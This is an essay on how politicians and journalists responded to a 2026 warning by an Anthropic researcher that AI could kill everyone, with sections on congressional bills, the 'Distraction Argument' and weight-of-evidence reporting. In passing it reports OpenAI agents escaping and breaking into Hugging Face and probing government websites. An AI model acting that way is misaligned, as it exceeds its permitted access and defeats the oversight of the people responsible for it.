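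| 25 June | A House committee advances a bill to put the federal AI standards centre into law | No House vote by mid-September |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Federal investigation of AI security incidents continues |
| July | Between 1,100 and 1,400 AI company employees (reports differ) ask for tools to pace AI development | No federal law |
| 23 July | Obernolte and colleagues introduce the FRONTIER Act | Not passed |
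| Week before Coxon's post | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence | Not passed |
| **8 September** | **Coxon posts his warning** | |
| 14 September | President Donald Trump calls the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | Has since created a task force on AI |
| 29 September | Trump and company leaders sign a safety accord | Voluntary |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Report due around the start of February 2027 |

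The strongest federal intervention of the year also came before Coxon's post, and no official measure since then has restricted a frontier AI company as severely. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the June order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July.

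The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act created it by turning part of the June draft into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes that draft as the product of negotiations between the parties. The act would require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing risk, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The committee vote on the standards centre (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026) also came more than ten weeks before Coxon's post.

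### What changed after 8 September

Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action within three days of the post. Some of their ideas look like direct reactions. Republican Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress the day after the post, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.

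Others promoted bills they had already written. Representative Ted Lieu had one requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems. Trahan wrote about researchers resigning and models escaping, then recommended the FRONTIER Act. The Next Web lists Sanders's promise of a bill to pause AI development among the reactions to Coxon, but Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Sanders and Casar had announced their plan the week before. The plan would halt advanced AI development until safety rules existed. The Next Web gives the same terms for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which it describes as a separate bill.

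Common Dreams also reports a Data for Progress poll in which 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the Sanders and Casar proposal and 25% opposed it. The pollster published this the day after Coxon's post, so it had probably done most of the interviews before the post appeared.

Fear of AI did not always lead politicians to want limits on it. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", but he also told Politico that he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones, a remark that Nellis (2026) attacks in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*. Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous can conclude that the United States should build it first. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted a pause in Anthropic's share offering, but the company published its prospectus in October and began selling shares in November.

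Congressional leaders could ignore the excitement because they controlled the timetable. The House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

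Trump's actions are harder to interpret. Five days after the "hoax" remark, he promised to create an "AI Force". In the same post he blamed Democrats for growing concern about data centres and AI risk, and said his administration would not hinder the industry. This suggests that he was responding to the public's worry without sharing it, and that a warning can influence a president who does not believe it if enough voters do.

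The accord that followed committed companies to internal controls and outside auditors. The task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities. Its vice-chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who dismissed the reaction to Coxon as a "doom loop" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

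That month, twenty other governments and the European Union adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council. Altman warned the ambassadors that humanity could lose control of the future to AI, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*. The ambassadors heard the warning directly from the companies, as Sunak had in 2023.

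Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result doesn't show how many voters were angry about a nearby data centre and how many were afraid of extinction. The campaigns suggest that data centres mattered more. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) names two surprise winners who ran on halting data centre construction, and reports that local ballot measures against data centres passed overwhelmingly. However, one new senator called for a federal agency to regulate frontier models.

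The new majority may do more than the old one, but bills not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found no agreement on how to proceed. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a select committee because it would take over part of their work. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee of both chambers, lost the Senate leadership contest to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea.

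### Was it the warning or the break-in?

Congress responded to the attack on Hugging Face weeks before Coxon resigned. By 11 August, 51 House Democrats had signed letters demanding explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic and calling for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 24 August, two weeks before the post, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September, with new rules on keeping models contained.

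Politicians' explanations also give more weight to the attacks than to the warnings. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill because "rogue AI agent swarms" had broken into public websites and systems. A letter from ten House members, three of them Republicans, called for an urgent response to "recent incidents". Representative Lori Trahan's announcement of the letter, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), mentions the attack on Hugging Face before the insiders' warnings.

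These explanations aren't conclusive. A senator who wants Republican votes has good reason to talk about hacking, which has already happened, even if it was a post about extinction that really frightened him. Both letters also came in the week after Coxon's warning, not in August, which supports Solender's claim that the warnings revived existing bills.

The warning may also have changed how people understood the attacks. Lau and colleagues report that the public worried mainly about cybersecurity in August and about loss of human control in September. A break-in by software can look like a failure of computer security until someone who built such systems says it may be the beginning of something worse. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) told viewers in Florida that Coxon's warning came weeks after "thousands" of agents escaped and broke into another company, though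 METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

New incidents also kept appearing. Anthropic disclosed one the day after Coxon's post, and later that month the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into or probed government websites. In October, officials took two steps that match the incidents more closely than the forecast, and that they could have taken without believing that AI might kill everyone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents about security failures, and three federal agencies published voluntary advice on managing incidents during tests.

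The attacks alone would probably have led to letters, investigations and some pressure for a vote. Coxon's post seems to have brought in many more politicians and made the subject more urgent, but no binding federal law has resulted from either.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think attention to extinction does damage even when it produces no laws, because it takes government time away from discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break this "Distraction Argument" into two premises, that talk of existential risk has four effects and that those effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

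| Claimed effect of talk about extinction | Main reply |
|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry |
| It lets technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, had similar influence while playing down risks |
| It lets companies steer discussion towards the future | Companies also respond to present problems that hurt their brands, as Google did over Gemini's inaccurate images |
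| It makes politicians concentrate on future AI | In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They also reject the assumption that attention is always zero-sum, since a rule that makes companies test their models could reduce both kinds of harm. They concede that there are some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do little to reduce the risk of extinction. They conclude that the evidence mostly doesn't support the argument. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

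The reply about executives looks weaker after the autumn of 2026. Company leaders warned about their technology, and the White House responded with an accord that the same leaders signed. In October Anthropic also circulated its own draft of a federal law, which would have let a court block a model only if an imminent disaster could kill or badly injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, for example through a bioweapon or a cyberattack. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws. Safety campaigners complained that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic agreed to reconsider parts of it. These events are close to what the critics predicted, although Trump opposed regulation and would have favoured voluntary measures anyway.

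Government action is better evidence against crowding out. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued late in the year that warnings of extinction became front-page news, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. In September 2026, while Coxon was still in the headlines, Newsom signed two bills on independent evaluators and auditors of AI, 13 on children's safety online and seven on data centres. On his last day for signing legislation, he signed another 13 AI bills, including one that stops employers from letting AI alone decide whom to fire. But he also vetoed some worker protections, including limits on replacing mental health workers with AI.

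California's legislature wrote these bills before Coxon's post, so the bills can't show what effect he had. But warnings of extinction had been in the news for more than three years by then, and they had not stopped legislators from working on present harms.

Funding for AI ethics research also continued after the warnings of 2023. The Ford Foundation had given the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, $1 million over three years in 2021. In August 2023 it gave the institute $1.1 million over two years, which raised the annual amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. Swoboda and colleagues add that Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or increased. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so this one may have been under consideration before the warnings, and ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything about AI. Funding and interest might have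 grown faster without the talk of extinction.

The survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi can't settle this question because they measured people's worries, not how legislatures use their time. One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that it "would be a waste" for the committee's staff to spend time learning about AI when a select committee could do it for them. In that office, at least, AI competes with other work. But an agency can combine the two, as the FTC did in its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered privacy policies and marketing as well as security incidents.

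Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why politicians should panic when they could use existing laws. The FTC took roughly that approach a month later. Marwick wants Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law and give regulators more capacity. Those are reasonable priorities, but Congress had failed to pass such a privacy law for years before extinction from AI became a political subject, so the warnings can't be the main obstacle.

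A proper test of whether warnings draw governments' attention away from present harms would count hearings, staff hours and spending on those harms before and after a major warning, then compare the changes with those in a legislature where the warning got less coverage. Britain's summit is the clearest case of existential risk taking up most of an agenda, but it displaced work on present harms only if the organisers would otherwise have held a summit on bias and fraud, rather than none at all.

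### Can one bad warning discredit the next?

Dramatic warnings could also make politicians less willing to listen. The same anonymous Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October, lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI company leaders, whom they saw as a political liability.

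A forecast with a date can make later warnings easier to dismiss. If humanity is still here in 2031, many people will remember Coxon's warning as a failed prediction. They would be mostly wrong, because he said insiders believed AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years also leaves survival far more likely than extinction. But a politician who wants to dismiss the next warning can ignore the difference between a risk and a prediction. Trump has already dismissed fear of AI in his "hoax" post, which compared it with the investigations and impeachments he had faced.

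So far, there is little sign that earlier warnings have made later ones easier to ignore. Hinton's warning and the joint statement did not prevent the much larger reaction in 2026. The ridicule of Blake Lemoine in 2022 also did not stop Anthropic from later telling investors that its models might be conscious. In late November, eleven weeks after Coxon's post, leading Democrats demanded restrictions in response to a new Axios report about safety alarms inside AI companies (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

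Democrats were already the more receptive party, though, and the new report described what employees had said inside the companies, which documents can confirm. A better test would be how Republicans and undecided politicians respond to another extinction forecast after the end of the decade.

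## How should a journalist report an insider's claim about AI?

When an insider resigns with a warning about AI, editors have to decide how to handle it before anyone can tell whether it is right. They can give both sides equal space, tell readers where most of the evidence lies, wait until somebody has checked the claim, or leave it out. These choices differ in how well they avoid spreading a false claim or keeping a true one from readers.

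### Equal space, due weight, waiting and silence

The case for giving each side equal space is that reporters rarely know who is right. In Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*, the journalism professor Sharon Dunwoody explains that instead of judging the truth, they quote each source accurately and include several views in the hope that one is correct. She respects both habits but thinks they mislead readers, who tend to take a balanced story to mean that nobody knows the answer. Accurate quotation can also make a claim look important. Medical papers that the *New York Times* covered received almost 75% more citations from other researchers than similar papers it did not cover.

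Dunwoody's alternative, weight-of-evidence reporting, keeps the accurate quotations and the range of views, but adds what most experts think is true. Her example is Richard Kerr's 2005 article in *Science* about whether global warming could shut down the Atlantic currents that warm Europe. Kerr included scientists who still saw a shutdown as a major concern, but made clear that most specialists expected only a slowdown. A reporter could treat an alarming AI forecast the same way, without hiding or endorsing it.

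The impartiality rules of the British regulator Ofcom (*Broadcast Code Section 5*) likewise do not require broadcasters to give every view equal time. In *How to balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting*, the philosopher Mikkel Gerken (2019) quotes BBC guidelines that called for "due weight", so that a minority view need not get as much weight as the prevailing consensus.

In *Climate Change*, a 2018 briefing for its journalists, the BBC admitted that it got coverage of the subject wrong too often. It told reporters that they did not need a "denier" for balance, just as they would not invite someone to deny the result of a football match. They could still include sceptics in debates about how fast and severe climate change would be, or what governments should do. They had to make clear whom a guest represented and whether that person had scientific authority, and might need to explain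 who funded the guest's organisation. Forecasts of extinction from AI resemble the questions about speed and severity that the BBC left open to debate.

The BBC has since rewritten its general guidelines. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports that the version in force since September 2025 puts impartiality before accuracy. The new order might not change any story, but it could encourage a nervous producer to look for an opposing guest even when the evidence doesn't call for one.

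Journalists can confirm some insider claims about AI before publishing them, but not others. Knight Science Journalism's *KSJ Science Editing Handbook* (2021) asks journalists to demand extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims. In *Should science journalists know science?*, the philosopher Viviane Fairbank rejects the usual view that science journalists mainly need scientific knowledge, and proposes an approach based on confirmation instead. This suits some AI stories, because a reporter who can't judge research on AI training can still ask to see an email. But nobody can confirm a forecast of extinction in advance, so an editor who waits for confirmation will never publish it.

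Journalists can reasonably leave out a claim that has no evidence and that nobody important is acting on. In Gerken's example, a story about tectonic plates need not mention the theory that the Earth is flat. Silence is less useful when people will hear the claim anyway, as with Blake Lemoine and Jacob Coxon, who both published their claims themselves. Editors could also hardly ignore President Donald Trump when he warned pregnant women against paracetamol in September 2025. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a medical review, criticises coverage that presented the president and scientists as two equal sides. It recommends following the example of a *Nature* article that prominently quoted several independent experts on the lack of evidence that the drug causes autism.

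### Reporting reasons as well as numbers

Gerken thinks two good journalistic ideals conflict. One is to report opposing views without favouring any, which makes weak claims look strong. The other is to report only the best-supported view, which would exclude new, untested ideas. He proposes instead that reporters should, whenever feasible, present opposing views in a way that reflects the strength and kind of scientific justification each one has. They need not include every view, but if they include a weak one, they should explain why it is weak.

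This is close to Dunwoody's proposal, which she and a colleague later renamed "weight of experts" because it asks reporters to tell readers how many experts are on each side. Gerken also wants reporters to give the reasons. For a medical finding, a reporter could explain that it comes from a randomised trial and why such trials are reliable. *A dangerous balancing act* quotes the science writer Boyce Rensberger on a similar principle, that balance means "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence".

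Reporting experts' reasons matters for AI because a head count tells readers little when experts are divided. Schipani argues in *Journalism and Public Trust in Science* that most science relevant to policy lacks a robust consensus. Readers can begin to judge the arguments about human extinction if they learn that Evan Hubinger points to the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence, while Gary Marcus doubts that any machine could kill every last person.

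Gerken concedes that reporters often lack the expertise, space or audience for such explanations. Extinction forecasts are a further difficulty because neither side has much of the kind of evidence that science usually provides. Reporters covering these forecasts should tell readers that.

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, their credentials and others' assessments of them, their interests and biases, and their past record.

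What he says about agreement is the most useful part for stories about insiders. When a second expert agrees with a first, the agreement adds evidence only if the second would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If a colleague of Coxon's would back a true warning 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, that colleague's support doubles the odds that the warning is true, but it adds nothing if the colleague would back a false one 80% of the time too. Experts who influence each other can still provide evidence, as long as the second has examined the first's reasons critically. Reporters who call an insider's colleagues should therefore ask how they reached their opinion and what would have changed it.

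An insider's interests are easier to check. Goldman cites research that found 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He thinks an expert's past record may be the best guide of all, because anyone can later check a prediction that only an expert could have made, such as the date of an eclipse. Reporters can look up what an insider predicted about AI two years ago, but success at forecasting what models can do is weak evidence that the insider is right about extinction.

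Goldman is more cautious about judging experts by how they debate. An expert who answers every objection may know more than one who doesn't, but a quick and polished reply may only show practice at debating. This is a reason for journalists not to let a television argument settle which expert the audience trusts.

### Do these statements correct readers' beliefs?

The climate change experiments by Imundo and David Rapp, described earlier, produced the most encouraging result. People who read contrarian views followed by a statement about the weight of evidence did not come to think experts agreed less, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the science. Rapp told Northwestern University that people use a reminder of the consensus when they get one.

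*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested two methods a broadcaster could use. Across three experiments, 887 people read about an invented disease and watched a mock television discussion of a vaccine against it. One guest attacked the vaccine's safety and the honesty of health authorities. The panel had either three supporters of the science and three deniers, or five supporters and one denier.

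Outnumbering the deniers had no detectable benefit, even in the experiment where all the guests spoke. A short text explaining beforehand how false balance misleads people did reduce the damage to viewers' attitudes, whether or not a scientist answered the denier and whether or not viewers cared much about the subject. The participants were highly educated, many of them students, so other audiences might respond differently. The first experiment had only 101 participants and could easily have missed a small benefit from outnumbering. But the results suggest that producers can't rely on viewers to draw the right conclusion from the number of guests on each side.

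Other results are less encouraging. In Koehler's experiments, quoting one expert from each side misled people even though they could see exactly how many experts held each view. Pacific Standard concluded that telling audiences how much support each view has is probably not enough. In another experiment mentioned earlier, a message disputing the consensus on climate change cancelled the effect of learning about the consensus. Imundo and Rapp may have got a better result because their participants read the correction last, whereas Koehler's saw the numbers and comments together. If so, a paragraph on expert opinion should come after the outlier's best quotation as well as before it.

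Giving reasons may help too. Gerken cites a study in which people who read about the strength of the evidence and the scientific consensus were more certain that vaccines do not cause autism than people who read about a controversy. In another, which tested 10,100 people on 52 divisive topics, most accepted factual corrections even when the corrections challenged their politics. CJR reports some evidence from outside the laboratory. In places where a programme helped American television weather presenters explain climate science, people were more likely to recognise that climate change is real and caused by humans, though some of the researchers who found this had ties to the programme.

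These studies mostly concern questions on which scientists agree. But expert estimates of the chance of extinction from AI range from almost zero to almost certain, so an accurate summary of them may leave readers more confused than before. Researchers could test this by giving people the Coxon story with or without such a summary, then asking what they think experts believe.

### Advice written for AI reporters

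In September 2022, three months after the LaMDA story, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published the best-known list of errors in AI journalism. Its 18 pitfalls include treating company spokespeople as neutral, attributing agency to software, and presenting a system's limitations as merely the opinion of "skeptics." Kapoor and Narayanan were mainly worried about articles that oversold AI products. Much of their advice still applies, but they did not design it for claims from an insider who attacks the company.

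The Associated Press added advice on AI to its stylebook in 2023. It told journalists to check companies' claims about the power of their technology, and to avoid attributing human characteristics to AI systems, on the grounds that they have no thoughts or feelings. The first instruction has the same gap as the 2022 list. Three years later, the agency's own report on Coxon named no expert who doubted that AI would kill everyone. When an insider claims that an AI has thoughts or feelings, the second instruction assumes the claim is false. Reporters can avoid misleading language without taking a side by writing that a chatbot "produced" a sentence about loneliness, not that it "confessed" to being lonely.

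Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* advises reporters covering warnings of catastrophe to explain who is warning and who funds them, look beyond utopia and apocalypse, avoid describing AI in human terms, and favour balanced voices over loud ones. The article also shows why editors might resist this advice. A *Guardian* journalist reported that the newspaper's story on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its story on best-case ones.

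The article's advice on funding is sound but one-sided. It calls for more scrutiny of effective altruism and the donors behind warnings, but explicitly sets aside the flaws of optimistic forecasts. A reporter should ask the same questions about an optimist who owns shares in an AI company. The article also asserts that the validity of the doomsday scenarios "hardly matters", but readers most need to know whether those scenarios are valid. Knowing who paid for a forecast gives a reporter a reason to check it, but the reporter still has to check the forecast itself.

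Newer guidance often covers questions other than how to report claims about AI. Broadcast reports, for example, that the BBC's 2025 guidelines put more emphasis on how programme-makers should use AI. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) discusses expert sources in general. He cites the media scholar Matt Carlson's argument that quotations let journalists pass the burden of proof to their sources. Much of the Coxon coverage did this, since "Coxon said" was accurate but didn't show whether anyone had checked the claim. Time also recalls that during the pandemic, journalists needed economists and child welfare experts as well as doctors. A story about extinction similarly needs people who understand war, disease or emergency planning, as well as people who build AI.

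### Cold fusion and Challenger

A rule that would have prevented the mistakes over cold fusion might also have suppressed a correct warning. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. In July 1985 he warned managers in a memo that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail and kill the crew. On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, he and other engineers argued against launching the shuttle Challenger the next morning. Managers overruled them, a seal failed, and seven astronauts died.

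Boisjoly was less isolated than people often assume. He had not taken his warning to the press, so the case can show only what each rule would have done. His claim was partly a forecast. It was also partly a witness claim, because he had seen soot that leaked past the seals on an earlier cold launch.

The evidence looked mixed that evening because seals had also suffered damage on a warm day. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the engineers and managers had not considered all the flights together. On the 24 earlier flights, there was damage on all four with seals at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was

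(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003.

Looking only at damaged flights hid the pattern, much as reading only about alarmed researchers hides what the others think.

| Rule | Cold fusion, spring 1989 | Boisjoly's warning, the night before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Makes the claim look evenly matched after most physicists have rejected it | Tells the public about the danger, but not how strong the evidence is |
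| Weight of expert opinion | Little help in the first days, right by May | Depends on whether the engineers or the managers count as the experts |
| Reasons for each view | Includes the missing neutrons from the start | Includes the damage on all four of the coldest flights |
| Waiting for a check | Works after about five weeks | Too late by morning |
| No coverage | Avoids the error, but a similar rule would have missed high-temperature superconductors | Buries a true warning |

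Giving reasons does best in both columns, though the right reasons are easy to pick in hindsight. People remember the Challenger warning because it came true, so, like cold fusion, it is a poor guide to how often lone claims are right.

How long an editor can safely wait to check an insider's warning depends on how soon the harm might come and how long the check would take. Waiting would have been a bad choice with the Challenger warning only because the launch was hours away. Coxon's warning was about the end of the decade, so a newspaper could have spent an extra day finding an expert who disagreed without putting anyone in danger.

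### Why an unlikely warning can deserve a story

Editors don't have to believe a warning to publish it. Suppose an insider warns that a product could kill 10,000 people, and an editor thinks there is a 2% chance that this is right. If it is right, a story has a 5% chance of leading someone to prevent the disaster. Publishing then saves an expected

0.02 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 10 lives.

There is also a 98% chance that the warning is false. Suppose a story presenting a false warning as credible would do as much harm as 20 deaths, through panic and wasted money, while a story explaining that the warning is probably wrong would do as much as two. The expected harm is then equivalent to 19.6 deaths for the first story and 1.96 for the second. The editor should therefore publish the second story but not the first. Even if the second story is only half as likely to lead to prevention, it saves an expected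 five lives, which still outweighs its expected harm.

This arithmetic can mislead when a claim is about everyone on Earth. If a prediction that all eight billion people will die has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and a story has the same 5% chance of preventing the deaths, publishing it would save an expected 400 lives. By that reasoning, newspapers should cover almost any stranger who predicts the end of the world. But another stranger could claim that publishing the prediction would cause the catastrophe, and the editor would have no more reason to believe one than the other. The probability has to be based on evidence that others can examine, such as a documented failure or a survey of experts. Extinction from AI meets that standard, since the typical AI researcher gives it about a 5% chance. That justifies covering the subject, but not presenting every predicted date or percentage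 as equally credible.

### What to ask about each kind of claim

Journalists should treat an insider's eyewitness account like any other allegation about a company. They should ask what the insider saw, who else was there and whether any document records it, and give the company a chance to respond. They should tell readers if the company refuses to release evidence, though a refusal doesn't make the claim true. If the claim is about what colleagues believe, journalists should contact colleagues the insider didn't suggest, including some on other teams. If they can confirm only part of a claim, they should specify which part.

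When an insider makes a forecast, the reporter needs to establish exactly what event they expect, by when and with what probability. The story should then explain whether the figure comes from a calculation or a personal judgement, and what assumptions it depends on about regulation or the pace of progress. It should also give the range of expert estimates, including the less exciting ones in the middle, because far more researchers think extinction has a 3% chance than are certain of it.

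When an insider claims that an AI system is conscious, the reporter should state that scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, a fact many reports leave out. The reporter should also find out what the system learned from and what the user typed before the striking reply, then ask the system a neutral question, as Nitasha Tiku did with LaMDA. If the chatbot denies being conscious, the reporter should treat that answer as cautiously as a claim to be conscious.

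Some statements, including Coxon's best-known sentence, need two of these treatments. An opening that keeps his colleagues' belief apart from the forecast inside it might read:

> Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has resigned from Anthropic, says that people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He worked at Anthropic for four months, after more than two years at OpenAI. He has released no documents, but three Anthropic colleagues have publicly supported him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, but did not explain how he arrived at the figure. Researchers disagree widely about the danger. In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, with no deadline. Others, such as the scientist Gary Marcus, think extinction is extremely unlikely.

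The opening of a news story can include Coxon's warning, his experience, his colleagues' support and the opinions of people who disagree, and still take less than a minute to read. Lack of space is therefore a poor excuse for leaving out the context. Later paragraphs should mention that he gave up shares in Anthropic but still owned some in OpenAI.

The LaMDA story needs a different emphasis, because almost no expert agreed with Lemoine and his own reasons were religious:

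> Google has suspended an engineer who believes that one of its chatbots has feelings. Blake Lemoine, whose job included testing whether the LaMDA system produced hateful language, says he reached this conclusion as a priest, not through science. AI researchers overwhelmingly disagree. LaMDA learned from human dialogue, so it could produce sentences about loneliness whether or not it felt anything. When a reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. That reply does not settle the matter either, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. Google says it reviewed the claim and found no evidence for it, but outsiders have not been able to examine the review.

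Neither opening will help people who read only the headline. "Google engineer says AI is sentient" is accurate but leaves out what the experts think. "Experts reject Google engineer's claim that chatbot has feelings" includes it and is only slightly longer. For Coxon, "Anthropic researcher quits over fears that AI could kill everyone" keeps the important word "could" and makes clear that this is his fear rather than an established finding.
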